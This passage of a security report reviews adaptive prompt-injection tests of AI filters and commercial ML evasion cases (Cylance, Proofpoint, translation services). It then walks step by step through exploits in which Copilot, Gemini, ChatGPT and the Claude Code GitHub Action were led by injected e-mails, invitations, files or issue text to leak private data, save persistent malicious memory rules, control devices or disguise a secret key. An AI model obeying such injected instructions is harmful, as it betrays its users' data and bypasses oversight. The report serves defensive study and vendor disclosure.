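| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 2% | 96% | 73% |
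| MELON, unknown to the attacker | Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 76% | 58% |
| MELON, known to the attacker | Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 95% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported the 2% figure, but Nasr and colleagues measured 5% in their own static test. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it stopped the agent from completing almost half of the ordinary tasks that the agent could complete without it.

The weakness of the static test is even clearer with GPT-5 Mini. The standard injection never worked on it, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model, and in 47% to 81% with one of the external defences. A developer who tested a defence on this model with the standard injection would have seen no successful attacks, even if the defence did nothing.

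The same search program, with little tuning, broke every defence in the table. This partly conflicts with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A language model that reads feedback and rewrites its attempts can adapt in a way that a fixed program can't, although people still did better than the search program.

### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues had results from both the competition and the search program for 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search program succeeded on 69% of them, using up to 800 queries on each. Between them, the competitors succeeded on all 29.

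This comparison favours the human competitors because it compares many of them with a single run of the program. Only three competitors tried all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Results varied a lot from run to run, so several independent runs might well have done better than the program's 69%.

Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, set to reason before acting, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without the defence. The criterion for success was stricter than in the table, because the agent also had to complete the user's task. MELON therefore seems to make attacks harder for the average person. In one PromptGuard challenge, however, competitors succeeded more often with the defence (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), which is hard to explain as an effect of the filter. Rates per submission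 are a poor measure of a defence, because competitors varied in skill and some sent the same text repeatedly.

### Why several filters may be no better than one

An operator whose filter misses some attacks will naturally think of adding another. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. Multiplying the rates suggests that only 0.1% get past all three. The correct formula is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) · P(B misses, given that A missed) · P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

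This gives 0.1% only if the filters fail independently. If B misses half of the attacks that A misses, and C misses 80% of those that remain, then 10% × 50% × 80% = 4% of attacks get through, forty times as many. If all three miss exactly the same attacks, the second and third filters add no protection.

The filters are unlikely to fail independently. Apart from Model Armor, whose design is secret, the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested were all small language models trained on mixtures of ordinary prompts and known attacks. An injection disguised as an office rule is unusual in all of their training data. An adaptive attacker can also search for inputs that every filter misses by adding one loss per filter, as Zhan and colleagues did for a single detector. If the system reveals which safeguard rejected an attempt, the attacker can also defeat the safeguards one at a time.

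Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters, but they give no separate success rates for the combinations. Zhan and colleagues didn't test combinations but thought they might be stronger. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that detectors based on quite different mechanisms should be harder to evade together than one improved detector. An extra filter can only shrink the set of inputs that get through, but developers have to measure whether it shrinks that set enough to stop an adaptive attacker. False alarms can also add up, so three filters that each block 2% of honest messages could together block up to 6%.

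### How large a budget the attacker should have

Even a filter that an expert can evade may be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attackers. In their tests, PIGuard reduced the success rate of the standard injection on Gemini from 30% to zero. That result may matter more than an expert's success rate to an operator who mainly worries about people copying attacks from the internet, provided the agent can still do its job with the filter running.

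The amount of computing power allowed in these tests is more controversial. Athalye and colleagues consider it pointless to limit the attacker to a few thousand steps. They write that a classifier that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This argument is reasonable when the attacker has a private copy of the model, but less so when the attacker must go through a service that can monitor its users' queries.

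*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) illustrates how much the attacker's budget matters against a current model. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% of the time at the largest budget.

The older models took less effort to attack. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search program typically first succeeded within 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and made little progress after 100 to 200. Most of the defences would therefore have failed even under a fairly tight limit on queries. Attackers using prompt injection may also find a limit easy to avoid, because they can develop the injection on their own account with the same assistant and send the victim only the finished version.

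### Certified defences

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer for a given image. Athalye and colleagues left two of them out of their study because of these proofs.

A linear classifier shows how such a proof works. Suppose the correct label's lead over its rival depends on three pixels with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. An attacker who moves every pixel by the full budget in the worst direction can reduce the lead by

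0.1 · (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.1

An image with a lead of 0.15 is therefore safe from every possible attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented, but an image with a lead of 0.08 is not. In a deep network, the effect of a change is much harder to calculate, so the defender usually has to use a cautious upper limit on that effect. As a result, many images get no certificate, even if no attack on them exists.

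The proof behind a certified defence covers only the stated kind of change. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues as a successful attack on certified defences. The attack makes changes that are larger than the certified budget but smooth enough that people hardly notice them, so it doesn't refute any proof. Certificates are harder to apply to prompt injection, because an attacker who controls a web page can write whole paragraphs, and there is no natural equivalent of a small limit ε on the size of the change.

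### Defences that have held up so far

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks and found one defence that clearly withstood them. The researchers hid secrets in a model's instructions and had another language model try to extract them over hundreds of rounds, learning from each failure. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each revealed all three secrets.

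The exception was a check in ordinary program code that inspected each reply before the user saw it. No secret got through in 15,000 attacks. Persuasion has no effect on such a check, because the code doesn't interpret text as instructions. But its developer has to know in advance what must not appear in a reply, which is possible for a password but much harder for harmful advice or an unwanted payment.

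*MINE* (2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious passages from documents, and tests it against an attacker who knows its full design. The attacker placed two hidden instructions at opposite ends of a document, both about the document's subject. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. This is better evidence than a static test, but the attack follows a single plan devised by the defence's own developers. Nasr and colleagues would also want a long automated search and attempts by outsiders.

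*RAISED* (2026) trains agents to ignore injections and claims robustness only to static attacks. It also tried an adaptive attack that learns from a reward, but in most cases the reward stayed at zero throughout, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leaves it out of the results, whereas many earlier papers would have presented it as a success.

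Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that restrict what an agent may do, such as those that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted material. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing these defences against attackers who know their rules, and describes the outcome of a strong attack as still unknown.

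## Researchers' exercises against commercial detectors, translators and face recognition

Companies rarely publish how their commercial products work, so an attacker, unlike a researcher re-testing a published defence, first has to find out what data the product uses and how it produces its results. Researchers did this in five exercises between 2019 and 2021, each time combining a laboratory technique with an ordinary weakness in how the company had set up its product.

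| Target | Laboratory technique | Ordinary weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's e-mail filter, 2019 | Surrogate trained on the target's scores | Scores written into message headers |
| Cylance's malware detector, 2019 | Search for one addition that works on many files | Model and scoring code on the customer's computer |
| Google, Bing and Systran translation, 2020 | Surrogate trained on the target's answers, then a gradient attack | Cheap public interface |
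| A face identification service, 2020 | Surrogate, then expectation over transformation | Interface that revealed whom the system could identify |
| A network like Kaspersky's malware detector, 2021 | Surrogate, then a gradient attack | Code for computing features on the customer's computer |

### Scores in e-mail headers

Proofpoint sells a filter that companies use to keep unwanted e-mail away from their staff. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for copying part of it. They worked for Silent Break Security, a firm that tests its clients' defences. According to MITRE, the attack went as follows:

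1. The researchers noticed that the filter wrote its scores into each message's header, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide.
2. They sent many e-mails through the filter and collected the scores.
3. They picked one score, which generally ran from 1 to 999 with higher numbers for safer messages, and trained a small neural network to predict it from the words in a message.
4. They searched this surrogate for influential words. "Calculation" and "asset" went with good scores, for example, and "unsub" with bad ones.
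5. They used what they had learned to write malicious e-mails, and the real filter gave these good scores.

A sender doesn't normally see the header that a recipient's filter adds. But if the address doesn't exist, the receiving mail server may return the message with the header attached. An outsider could therefore collect scores by writing to made-up addresses. A score between 1 and 999 also carries far more information than a verdict of spam or not spam, which makes a surrogate easier to train.

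MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws lists this weakness as *CVE-2019-20634* and gives the attacker's goal as delivering malicious e-mails. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, and disputes how much the attack could achieve. According to the company, the copied engine detects only spam, not viruses, and the score in question is an intermediate value that doesn't directly decide what gets blocked. Proofpoint also says that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also use a newer engine that adjusts its scoring in real time for each recipient, so a copy made from one batch of scores wouldn't match it.

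These objections concern the damage, not the copying, and Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected every version of its e-mail protection product. The objections are hard to assess because MITRE does not say how many of the crafted e-mails reached an inbox. A good intermediate score may have worked against some customers but not others.

Proofpoint left the fix to its customers. It recommended a setting that rejects mail to non-existent addresses before another server can return it. It made removing the scores from the headers only an optional extra step, although it said this would not make the filter less effective.

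### Copying three translation services

An attacker can copy a service that hides its scores by training a model on its answers. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, showed this with translation services from Google, Bing and Systran, which return only the translated text. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences, collected the German translations and trained a surrogate on the pairs. They estimate the data could cost as little as $10.

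They compared the surrogates with the originals using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The table shows the results on news articles, then those of an attack that changes a few words of a sentence so that one word of the translation becomes its opposite.

| Service | BLEU, service | BLEU, surrogate | Attack success rate on the surrogate | Share of those attacks that also worked on the service |
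|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 87.5% | 22.0% |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 79.5% | 12.0% |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 77.0% | 23.0% |

The last column counts only attacks that had already fooled the surrogate. Multiplying the two percentages gives success rates of about 19%, 10% and 18% over all the sentences tried.

The researchers computed the changes much as GCG later did for chatbots, using a shortlist of 50 replacements for each word or piece of a word. In one example, Google translated a cry for help about a temperature of 102°F (39°C) but gave the temperature as a mild 22°C.

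Wallace and colleagues also searched for phrases that disrupt the translation of any sentence. One phrase made Bing leave out the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 tests. Another, a single German word repeated seven times, made Systran's translations almost unrelated to those it produced without the phrase, with a BLEU overlap of 5.46. When the researchers added seven random word pieces instead, the overlap stayed at around 60, so the damage came from the particular word and not just from adding text.

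Another attack used gibberish that the services translated as threats or insults. It transferred between 11.0% and 17.5% of the time, but a strange translation of gibberish is less serious than a wrong temperature. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation using Paraphrase*, Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues later set a stricter standard, under which the altered sentence must keep its meaning while the translation loses it.

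The surrogates helped, but an attacker could have done without them. When Wallace and colleagues computed attacks on a model trained only on public translations, 8.8% worked on Google, about half the rate for attacks computed on the surrogate. The copying itself was worth more for Nepali, where their surrogate scored 22.0 BLEU, compared with 22.1 for Google and 15.1 for the best public system.

MITRE writes that Wallace and colleagues identified the services' training data and model designs from published papers, but they describe the services as black boxes whose design and data they didn't know. Their simulations suggest that this knowledge would have made little difference. A surrogate model of a different type, trained on different sentences, scored 33.8 BLEU against the original's 34.6, although it needed three times as much data.

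The companies had kept their parameters secret, but that didn't prevent copying. Wallace and colleagues proposed another defence, in which the service generates 100 translations of each sentence and returns a good one that would push a surrogate's training in the wrong direction. In a simulation, one setting lowered the surrogate's score by 1.8 points and the service's own by 0.8. The strongest setting reduced the transfer rate from 38% to 27%, which is a small gain for the extra computation.

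The researchers reported the flaws to all three companies and sent them the proposed defence. MITRE does not mention a reply or any change to the services, so it is unclear how long the attacks kept working after April 2020.

### One list of strings against Cylance

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to decide whether a program file was malicious. The network ran on the customer's own computer, so anyone who installed the product also had the model. An Australian security firm explains how it used this in Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019):

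1. The researchers switched on detailed logging, which displayed a score for each file from −1000 (malicious) to +1000 (harmless). A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, scored −852.
2. They took the software apart and found a scoring function that they could call from a program of their own. They could now score any file privately, as often as they liked.
3. They learned that the network used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on the text strings in a file. Strings are easy to add, whereas most other features are hard to change without breaking the program.
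4. They found a separate list of exceptions, which could override the network's verdict on particular families of programs. One entry was a popular online game. They guessed that Cylance had also retrained the network to accept the game, so that the game's strings would now look harmless to it.
5. They bought the game, copied the strings from its main program and added them to the end of the Mimikatz file. The score rose to 999.

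The added text never runs, so the malware works as before. The researchers cut the list from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes by keeping only strings that the network recognised. After they added the list several times to each of 384 malicious files, Cylance's software classified 88.54% of them as harmless. One of the researchers said the research and write-up took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

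Skylight Cyber's researchers say they used the list of exceptions only to choose a game, whose strings then fooled the main network. They had considered disguising malware as one of the exceptions, but gave up because thousands of features would have had to match. MITRE instead attributes the attack's success to the list, which it calls a secondary model that overrode the first. The researchers are the better authority on their own attack, and if they are right, Cylance could not have stopped it by deleting the whole list.

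The researchers published on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance, because they considered their method a bypass rather than a software vulnerability. Cylance announced a fix three days later. The fix added checks for tampering, made the model detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance also denied that the bypass was universal.

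CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85% according to others and 50% in Cylance's own tests, and concludes that the attack was easy either way. The Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the fix to stop the strings used in this attack, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room for similar tricks.

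Cylance told the Center that it had fully repaired the flaw, but on 7 September Skylight Cyber reported that the original attack still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they couldn't check this. The researchers gave a conference talk and released the list of strings the same day, which is probably why MITRE dates the case to September rather than July.

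Other malware classifiers had the same weakness. According to CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attack*, the winner of a 2019 contest to evade malware classifiers succeeded 100% of the time, also by adding text to files. CrowdStrike competes with Cylance, but the contest result doesn't depend on CrowdStrike's opinion of Cylance's product.

### Kaspersky's attack with knowledge of the features

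A company can keep its model away from attackers by running it on its own servers. The customer's computer then calculates each file's features and sends only those. An attacker can study the code that calculates them and have any file scanned, but can't see the model. In *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021), Kaspersky tested how much protection this gives.

Kaspersky's researchers attacked a network they had built to resemble the one in the company's product. MITRE describes the target as one of Kaspersky's own antimalware models, which makes the test sound more realistic than it was. In 2020 Palo Alto Networks, another security company, similarly evaded a model built to perform like its own detector of malware traffic.

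Kaspersky trained its network on about 300 million files and set it to raise one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, which let it detect about 60% of malware. The attackers could add new sections to a file but couldn't change existing ones, because that might break the program. They had to hide suspicious content without removing any, like the PDF attackers of 2013, who could only add keywords.

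With full access to the network, the researchers made it miss about 89% of the malicious files it had previously detected. Changing only the strings worked for 80%, and changing only the statistics of the added sections worked for 73%. They then trained surrogates of various designs on new files, labelled by either the product's full scan or the original network. Attacks computed on these surrogates needed more steps but did about as well as the attack with full access, and sometimes better. Hiding the parameters therefore gave little protection once the attacker knew the features.

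Kaspersky took one shortcut that makes these results slightly less realistic. The network receives strings as a long row of zeros and ones, in which each string sets several entries to one. The researchers set single entries to one without finding real strings that would produce the change, so they were partly altering lists of features instead of working malware. They say this has almost no effect on how the altered samples are generated.

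The researchers also tried to build one section that would hide any malware, but it worked for only 17% of files, and a small set of such sections worked for 25–30%. This detector looks much harder to fool than Cylance's, though the attacks differed. The universal sections imitated only statistics such as how often each byte value occurs, while the attack on Cylance used strings. The researchers also found that certain strings often lowered the malware score, so a universal list of strings might have worked better.

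Two of the defences they tried, distillation and training with added noise, failed. A third checked whether repeated runs of the network agreed, as did a detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017. This third defence caught half of the altered files but also flagged around 10% of the unaltered ones. If it flagged harmless files at the same rate, it would raise 10,000 times as many false alarms as the company allowed its detector.

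Kaspersky also describes a defence that prevents this type of attack by design, but gives no test results of its own. Suppose a detector adds 5 points for suspicious code, subtracts 1 point for each harmless-looking string and flags any file that scores above 2. A malicious file with one such string scores 4. If an attacker adds two more, it scores 2 and passes. In a monotonic detector, no feature can subtract points, so adding content to a file can't lower its score. This would also have stopped the attack on Cylance. But the detector would have to ignore all evidence that a file is harmless, which would probably make it less accurate, and attackers could still try to disguise the suspicious code itself.

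The company was attacking its own technology, so the article includes its reply. The company says its products also watch how programs behave and pass unclear cases to human analysts, so fooling one network doesn't get malware past the product. The other layers evidently catch a lot, because the network alone found only about 60% of what the full product did. But the researchers don't report testing whether those layers would have caught the altered files.

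### A printed pattern against face identification

MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face identification service in a case MITRE dates to 2020. Using a valid account, the team first queried the service to learn which people it could identify. It then trained a surrogate model on public data and used expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, to compute a pattern that would still work after printing. When the team placed the printed pattern in front of the camera, the service identified the wrong person, as intended.

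The only account comes from the attackers. MITRE doesn't name the service or say how often the attack worked, at what distances or in what light, and it mentions no response from the vendor. The case shows that the method can work on a commercial service, but not how reliably.

### How much ordinary security could have prevented

Carlini's *Adversarial attacks that matter* lists three obstacles that make malware detectors harder to attack than laboratory classifiers: the attacker can make almost no queries, doesn't know the features and doesn't know the type of model. The attacker doesn't have to keep the change small, though, because nobody looks at a program file the way they look at a photograph. Cylance removed all three obstacles by putting the model and its scoring function on every customer's computer. Kaspersky kept the model hidden but exposed the features.

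In another case in MITRE's catalogue, Microsoft's red team used a valid account to enter the network behind an internal service and took the model file and training data. It computed adversarial examples in private, then used them on the service. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) concluded from a red-team exercise at Microsoft that access control and permissions are still the most important protection for such systems.

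That advice applies well to leaked scores and unguarded model files. It would not have stopped the researchers from copying the translation services, because they used the services much as any customer could. A query limit would have slowed the copying, but it would also have affected customers with a lot of text to translate.

### Failed attempts, chosen targets and later fixes

Nobody knows how many failed attacks went unpublished alongside these five cases. If ten teams each attack a different product and only the two successful ones publish, readers see two successes in two attempts. Skylight's researchers told SearchSecurity that they chose Cylance because it was well known, relied almost entirely on AI and was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but found it harder to obtain. Their result therefore does not show how CrowdStrike's product would have done,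 and a company can escape this sort of scrutiny by making its software difficult to buy.

In the test of four commercial cars, two of the researchers' 30 combinations succeeded. If the researchers had left out the failures, they would have seemed to have a dependable way of hiding stop signs.

How well the fixes worked is just as uncertain. The attackers are known to have retested only one of these vendors' products after a fix, Cylance's, and they could check only the home edition. Even a careful retest would soon have become outdated, because companies regularly retrain their models. These exercises are therefore weak evidence about the detectors and translators on sale in 2026, though retraining alone doesn't remove the basic weaknesses, such as features that an attacker can add at will. The exercises also can't show whether criminals use the same methods. The altered phishing pages that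 one vendor found in its logs are better evidence on that question.

Recent exercises have increasingly targeted chatbots and their tools. The altered panda picture that fooled three consumer chatbots in 2026 resembles the older attacks in method. The last two cases in the July 2026 edition of MITRE's catalogue involve hidden instructions, one in e-mails that ChatGPT reads and the other in material that a programming assistant processes.

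## Researchers' exercises against AI assistants and agents

Anyone can send an e-mail to someone who uses an AI assistant, and the assistant may read it. Researchers have used this and similar openings to attack assistants from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with prompt injection. The attacks follow the same chain, and companies place a different defence at each link:

1. Outside text enters the model's context, meaning all the text the model works from when it writes an answer. Filters try to recognise injected instructions and keep them out.
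2. The model treats the text as an instruction. Developers train models to resist this and tell them which material to distrust.
3. The model uses the user's permissions, for example to open private files. Developers restrict which tools the model can run, or have it ask the user first.
4. Private data leaves the system, or the assistant does something else the attacker wants. Companies remove suspicious links, block unknown websites and scan outgoing text for passwords.

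Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, had seen data thefts of this kind demonstrated in a dozen products by June 2025. He warns that any system is at risk if it combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

In one case in MITRE's catalogue, researchers opened a ticket containing instructions on a company's public support page. A support engineer then asked Claude to help with the ticket. Claude had access to other tickets that the researchers couldn't see, and the instructions made it collect the details of those tickets and post them as a reply, where the researchers could read them.

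The next four products had more defences, and the attackers had to get past each of them.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Office programs, answers questions by searching the user's e-mails and files and adding what it finds to the model's context. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one e-mail. They named the attack EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

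Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public information:

1. The attacker e-mails an employee. Microsoft's injection filter looks for instructions aimed at an AI, so the attacker words them as an ordinary request to the person reading. The e-mail also asks that nobody mention it in a reply, which keeps Copilot from naming it as a source.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot retrieves the attacker's e-mail along with internal material and follows the instructions, which tell it to write the sensitive information into a web address.
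3. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers. But the program that does this recognises only the most common way of writing a link, and the attacker uses another. At this point, the employee would still have to click.
4. The attacker therefore has Copilot present the address as an image, which the chat window tries to load by itself.
5. The window's content security policy, a list of websites from which it may load material, blocks the attacker's site. However, the list includes a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request. The attacker sends the request through this service, and the information arrives at the attacker's server as part of the address.

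The three defences failed for similar reasons. The injection filter checked for suspicious wording, the link remover checked for one type of link, and the content security policy checked where a request went first but not where it ended up.

EchoLeak was probably not the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system, although Reddy and Gujral call it that. In an earlier exercise in MITRE's catalogue, a researcher's web page made ChatGPT display an image whose address contained the user's chat history. Loading the image sent the history to the researcher's server. The user had to ask ChatGPT to read that page, whereas an EchoLeak attacker only had to send an e-mail. EchoLeak also got past more defences. Willison describes it as an extended variant of already familiar attacks.

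### The delayed action in Google's Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants with calendar invitations. Gemini divides its work between several agents. An orchestrator agent talks to the user, plans the work and can launch other agents, such as a calendar agent or one that controls home devices.

Google had two safeguards against injections that spread from one agent to another. Only the orchestrator could launch an agent, and each agent's context stayed private. The researchers got past both:

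1. The attacker sends the victim an invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar may add it automatically.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent reads the titles and passes them to the orchestrator.
3. The instructions tell Gemini to do nothing until the victim writes something like "thanks".
4. The victim thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator launches the home agent, which opens the windows.

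The calendar agent never launches anything and its context stays private, so both safeguards work as designed. But the orchestrator must receive the calendar agent's output to answer the question, and that output includes the instructions.

The delay had been used before, in a 2024 exercise where a researcher sent an e-mail that told Gemini to wait for the user's next request and then fetch a private document. According to MITRE, the delay was meant to get around controls on automatic tool use. Because the tool runs just after the user sends a message, the action can look like a response to that message. In MITRE's account, the exercise ended with the document's text in the victim's own chat, where the attacker couldn't see it. Nassi and colleagues added ways to get data out and to control devices.

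The researchers used two invitations to steal data. One made Gemini write the titles of the user's meetings into a web address whenever the user asked about the calendar. The other made it open that address when the user said thanks. In the demonstration, the address contained six meeting titles. On Android phones, the researchers also got Gemini to start a Zoom call that filmed the user.

The researchers demonstrated slightly fewer than the 14 scenarios they claim. They did not repeat one, planting disinformation in Gemini's long-term memory, because another researcher had already shown it. They say attackers could build another, a self-spreading worm, from their method of stealing e-mails. They ran all the tests on their own accounts and don't report how often the attacks failed.

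The researchers rate 73% of the threats as high to critical risks. The likelihood part of this rating measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it. They expect their recommended defences to reduce the likelihood to "unlikely", with an average score of 1.17, just below the 1.2 that would count as "moderately likely". In calculating that score, they assume the attacker would need a cluster of graphics processors and several months to prepare.

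This seems optimistic, because one recommended defence works much like MELON, which rarely stopped attackers who knew its design. The recommended defence compares what the assistant does with and without the outside material.

Nassi and colleagues call their method a "1/2-click" attack because the victim doesn't click on anything but has to ask about meetings or e-mails. EchoLeak is usually called a zero-click attack, but it too works only after the victim asks Copilot a question, so the labels don't mean that one attack needs less from the victim than the other.

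### ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and it can keep notes about its user in a memory that carries over between chats. Earlier attacks had made ChatGPT add private data to a web address and open it, much as in EchoLeak. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the security company got around OpenAI's restriction on how ChatGPT could write web addresses. The attacker's e-mail contains a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT finds the private data and opens the matching addresses one after another, while the attacker's server records which ones it opens. Each request reveals one character, so a nine-character name takes nine requests. The restriction didn't prevent this because ChatGPT never changes an address. OpenAI also needed to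 restrict which addresses ChatGPT could open.

The requests come from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer has little to detect. The theft also happens before ChatGPT shows its answer.

Radware then looked for a way to continue the theft in later chats. OpenAI had two restrictions in place to prevent this. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service, it couldn't use its memory in the same chat, and it couldn't open an attacker's address that was stored in memory. But the reverse order still worked, so ChatGPT could read its memory first and use a connected service afterwards:

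1. The victim gives ChatGPT a file that the attacker has shared. Instructions in the file make ChatGPT save two rules to its memory.
2. One rule tells ChatGPT to find a particular e-mail from the attacker whenever the user sends a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The other tells it to save any sensitive information the user mentions.
3. In every new chat, ChatGPT reads the rules, opens the e-mail and carries out the theft before it answers.

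The memory contains no addresses, only a reference to an e-mail that does, so the ban on opening stored addresses has no effect.

The Gemini attack is less persistent than ZombieAgent, whose rules apply to every message until someone deletes them. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses such attacks as a series of stages, the calendar instructions can work again when the user asks about events, but this isn't guaranteed.

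Other researchers had already shown that a shared document could change ChatGPT's memory. In a case in MITRE's catalogue, a researcher used such a document to plant false facts, with tiny text the same colour as the background. The chat window showed that ChatGPT had updated its memory, but nobody had to approve the change. Radware similarly altered a user's stored medical history, which made ChatGPT give harmful medical advice.

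Radware also describes a way for the attack to spread. The e-mail makes ChatGPT send addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker, whose server automatically sends the same e-mail to each one.

Radware claims a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack, but doesn't say how many attempts this is based on or what they involved. There is better evidence that the attack worked at all, because Bugcrowd, which received the report on OpenAI's behalf, reproduced it.

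### The Claude Code GitHub Action

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. It can run automated jobs, called workflows, on a temporary computer when someone reports a problem or proposes a change. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action adds Claude to these workflows, for example to review proposed changes. On a public project, strangers can write some of the text that Claude reads, and the temporary computer may hold keys to other services.

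Anthropic had prepared for this. When strangers could trigger the workflow, Claude's commands ran without access to the keys, and Anthropic also supported running them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude's tool for reading files had no such protection. Its researchers used the gap as follows:

1. The attacker posts text on the project's page that asks for a supposed compliance review.
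2. Claude uses the file-reading tool to open a system file that includes the project's secret key for Anthropic's service.
3. Claude would probably refuse to reveal a key, so the text asks for it in a slightly altered form. The change also gets the key past GitHub's own scanner, which looks for the known patterns of such keys.
4. Claude posts the altered key in a comment, writes it to a log or sends it to a website, depending on what the workflow allows. The attacker then restores the original key.

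A project's workflow settings are public, so the attacker can find out beforehand which of these exits is available.

Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model look for weaknesses without the source code, but it found nothing useful in an hour. They found the flaw after giving a model the code and directing its work themselves. Microsoft got the code without Anthropic's help, so an attacker could have found the flaw the same way.

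A researcher known as RyotaK found a separate flaw in the same product. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, he has reported about 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system. Anthropic can fix these one at a time, but with so many already found, more probably remain.

### Vendors' fixes and the search for victims

All four companies fixed the reported flaws before the researchers published their work. Only Microsoft's customers have been told whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

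| Case | Reported | Fixed | Exploitation by real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | Microsoft found none |
| Gemini invitations | 22 February 2025 | Before August 2025 | Neither Google nor the researchers mention any |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Radware mentions none |
| Claude Code GitHub Action | 29 April 2026 | 5 May 2026 | Microsoft doesn't say |

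Microsoft's notice about EchoLeak confirms the central claim that an outsider could obtain information from Copilot over a network. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* attributes to Microsoft the stronger statement that attackers did not access users' sensitive data. Microsoft is well placed to know this because stolen data would have passed through its servers, but it also has an interest in saying that no data was accessed.

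Microsoft made the fix on its servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common type of link from incoming outside material. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Reddy and Gujral list further defences and say which parts of the attack each would have stopped. They attribute these results to "our tests" in one sentence but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the list is only informed opinion.

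Google described the Gemini scenarios as "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out and filmed the attacks. It improved its detection of suspicious links and injected instructions, and now asks users to confirm risky actions. Google tested these changes itself with the original attacks and many variations. That is better than repeating the same prompts, but injection filters have often passed such tests and then failed against adaptive attacks. The confirmations are probably more useful because they let users stop an action even when the filter has missed the instruction behind it, but only if users read what they are approving.

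OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent. The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* that ChatGPT can no longer open most links from e-mails. This restriction covers which address ChatGPT opens as well as how the address is worded.

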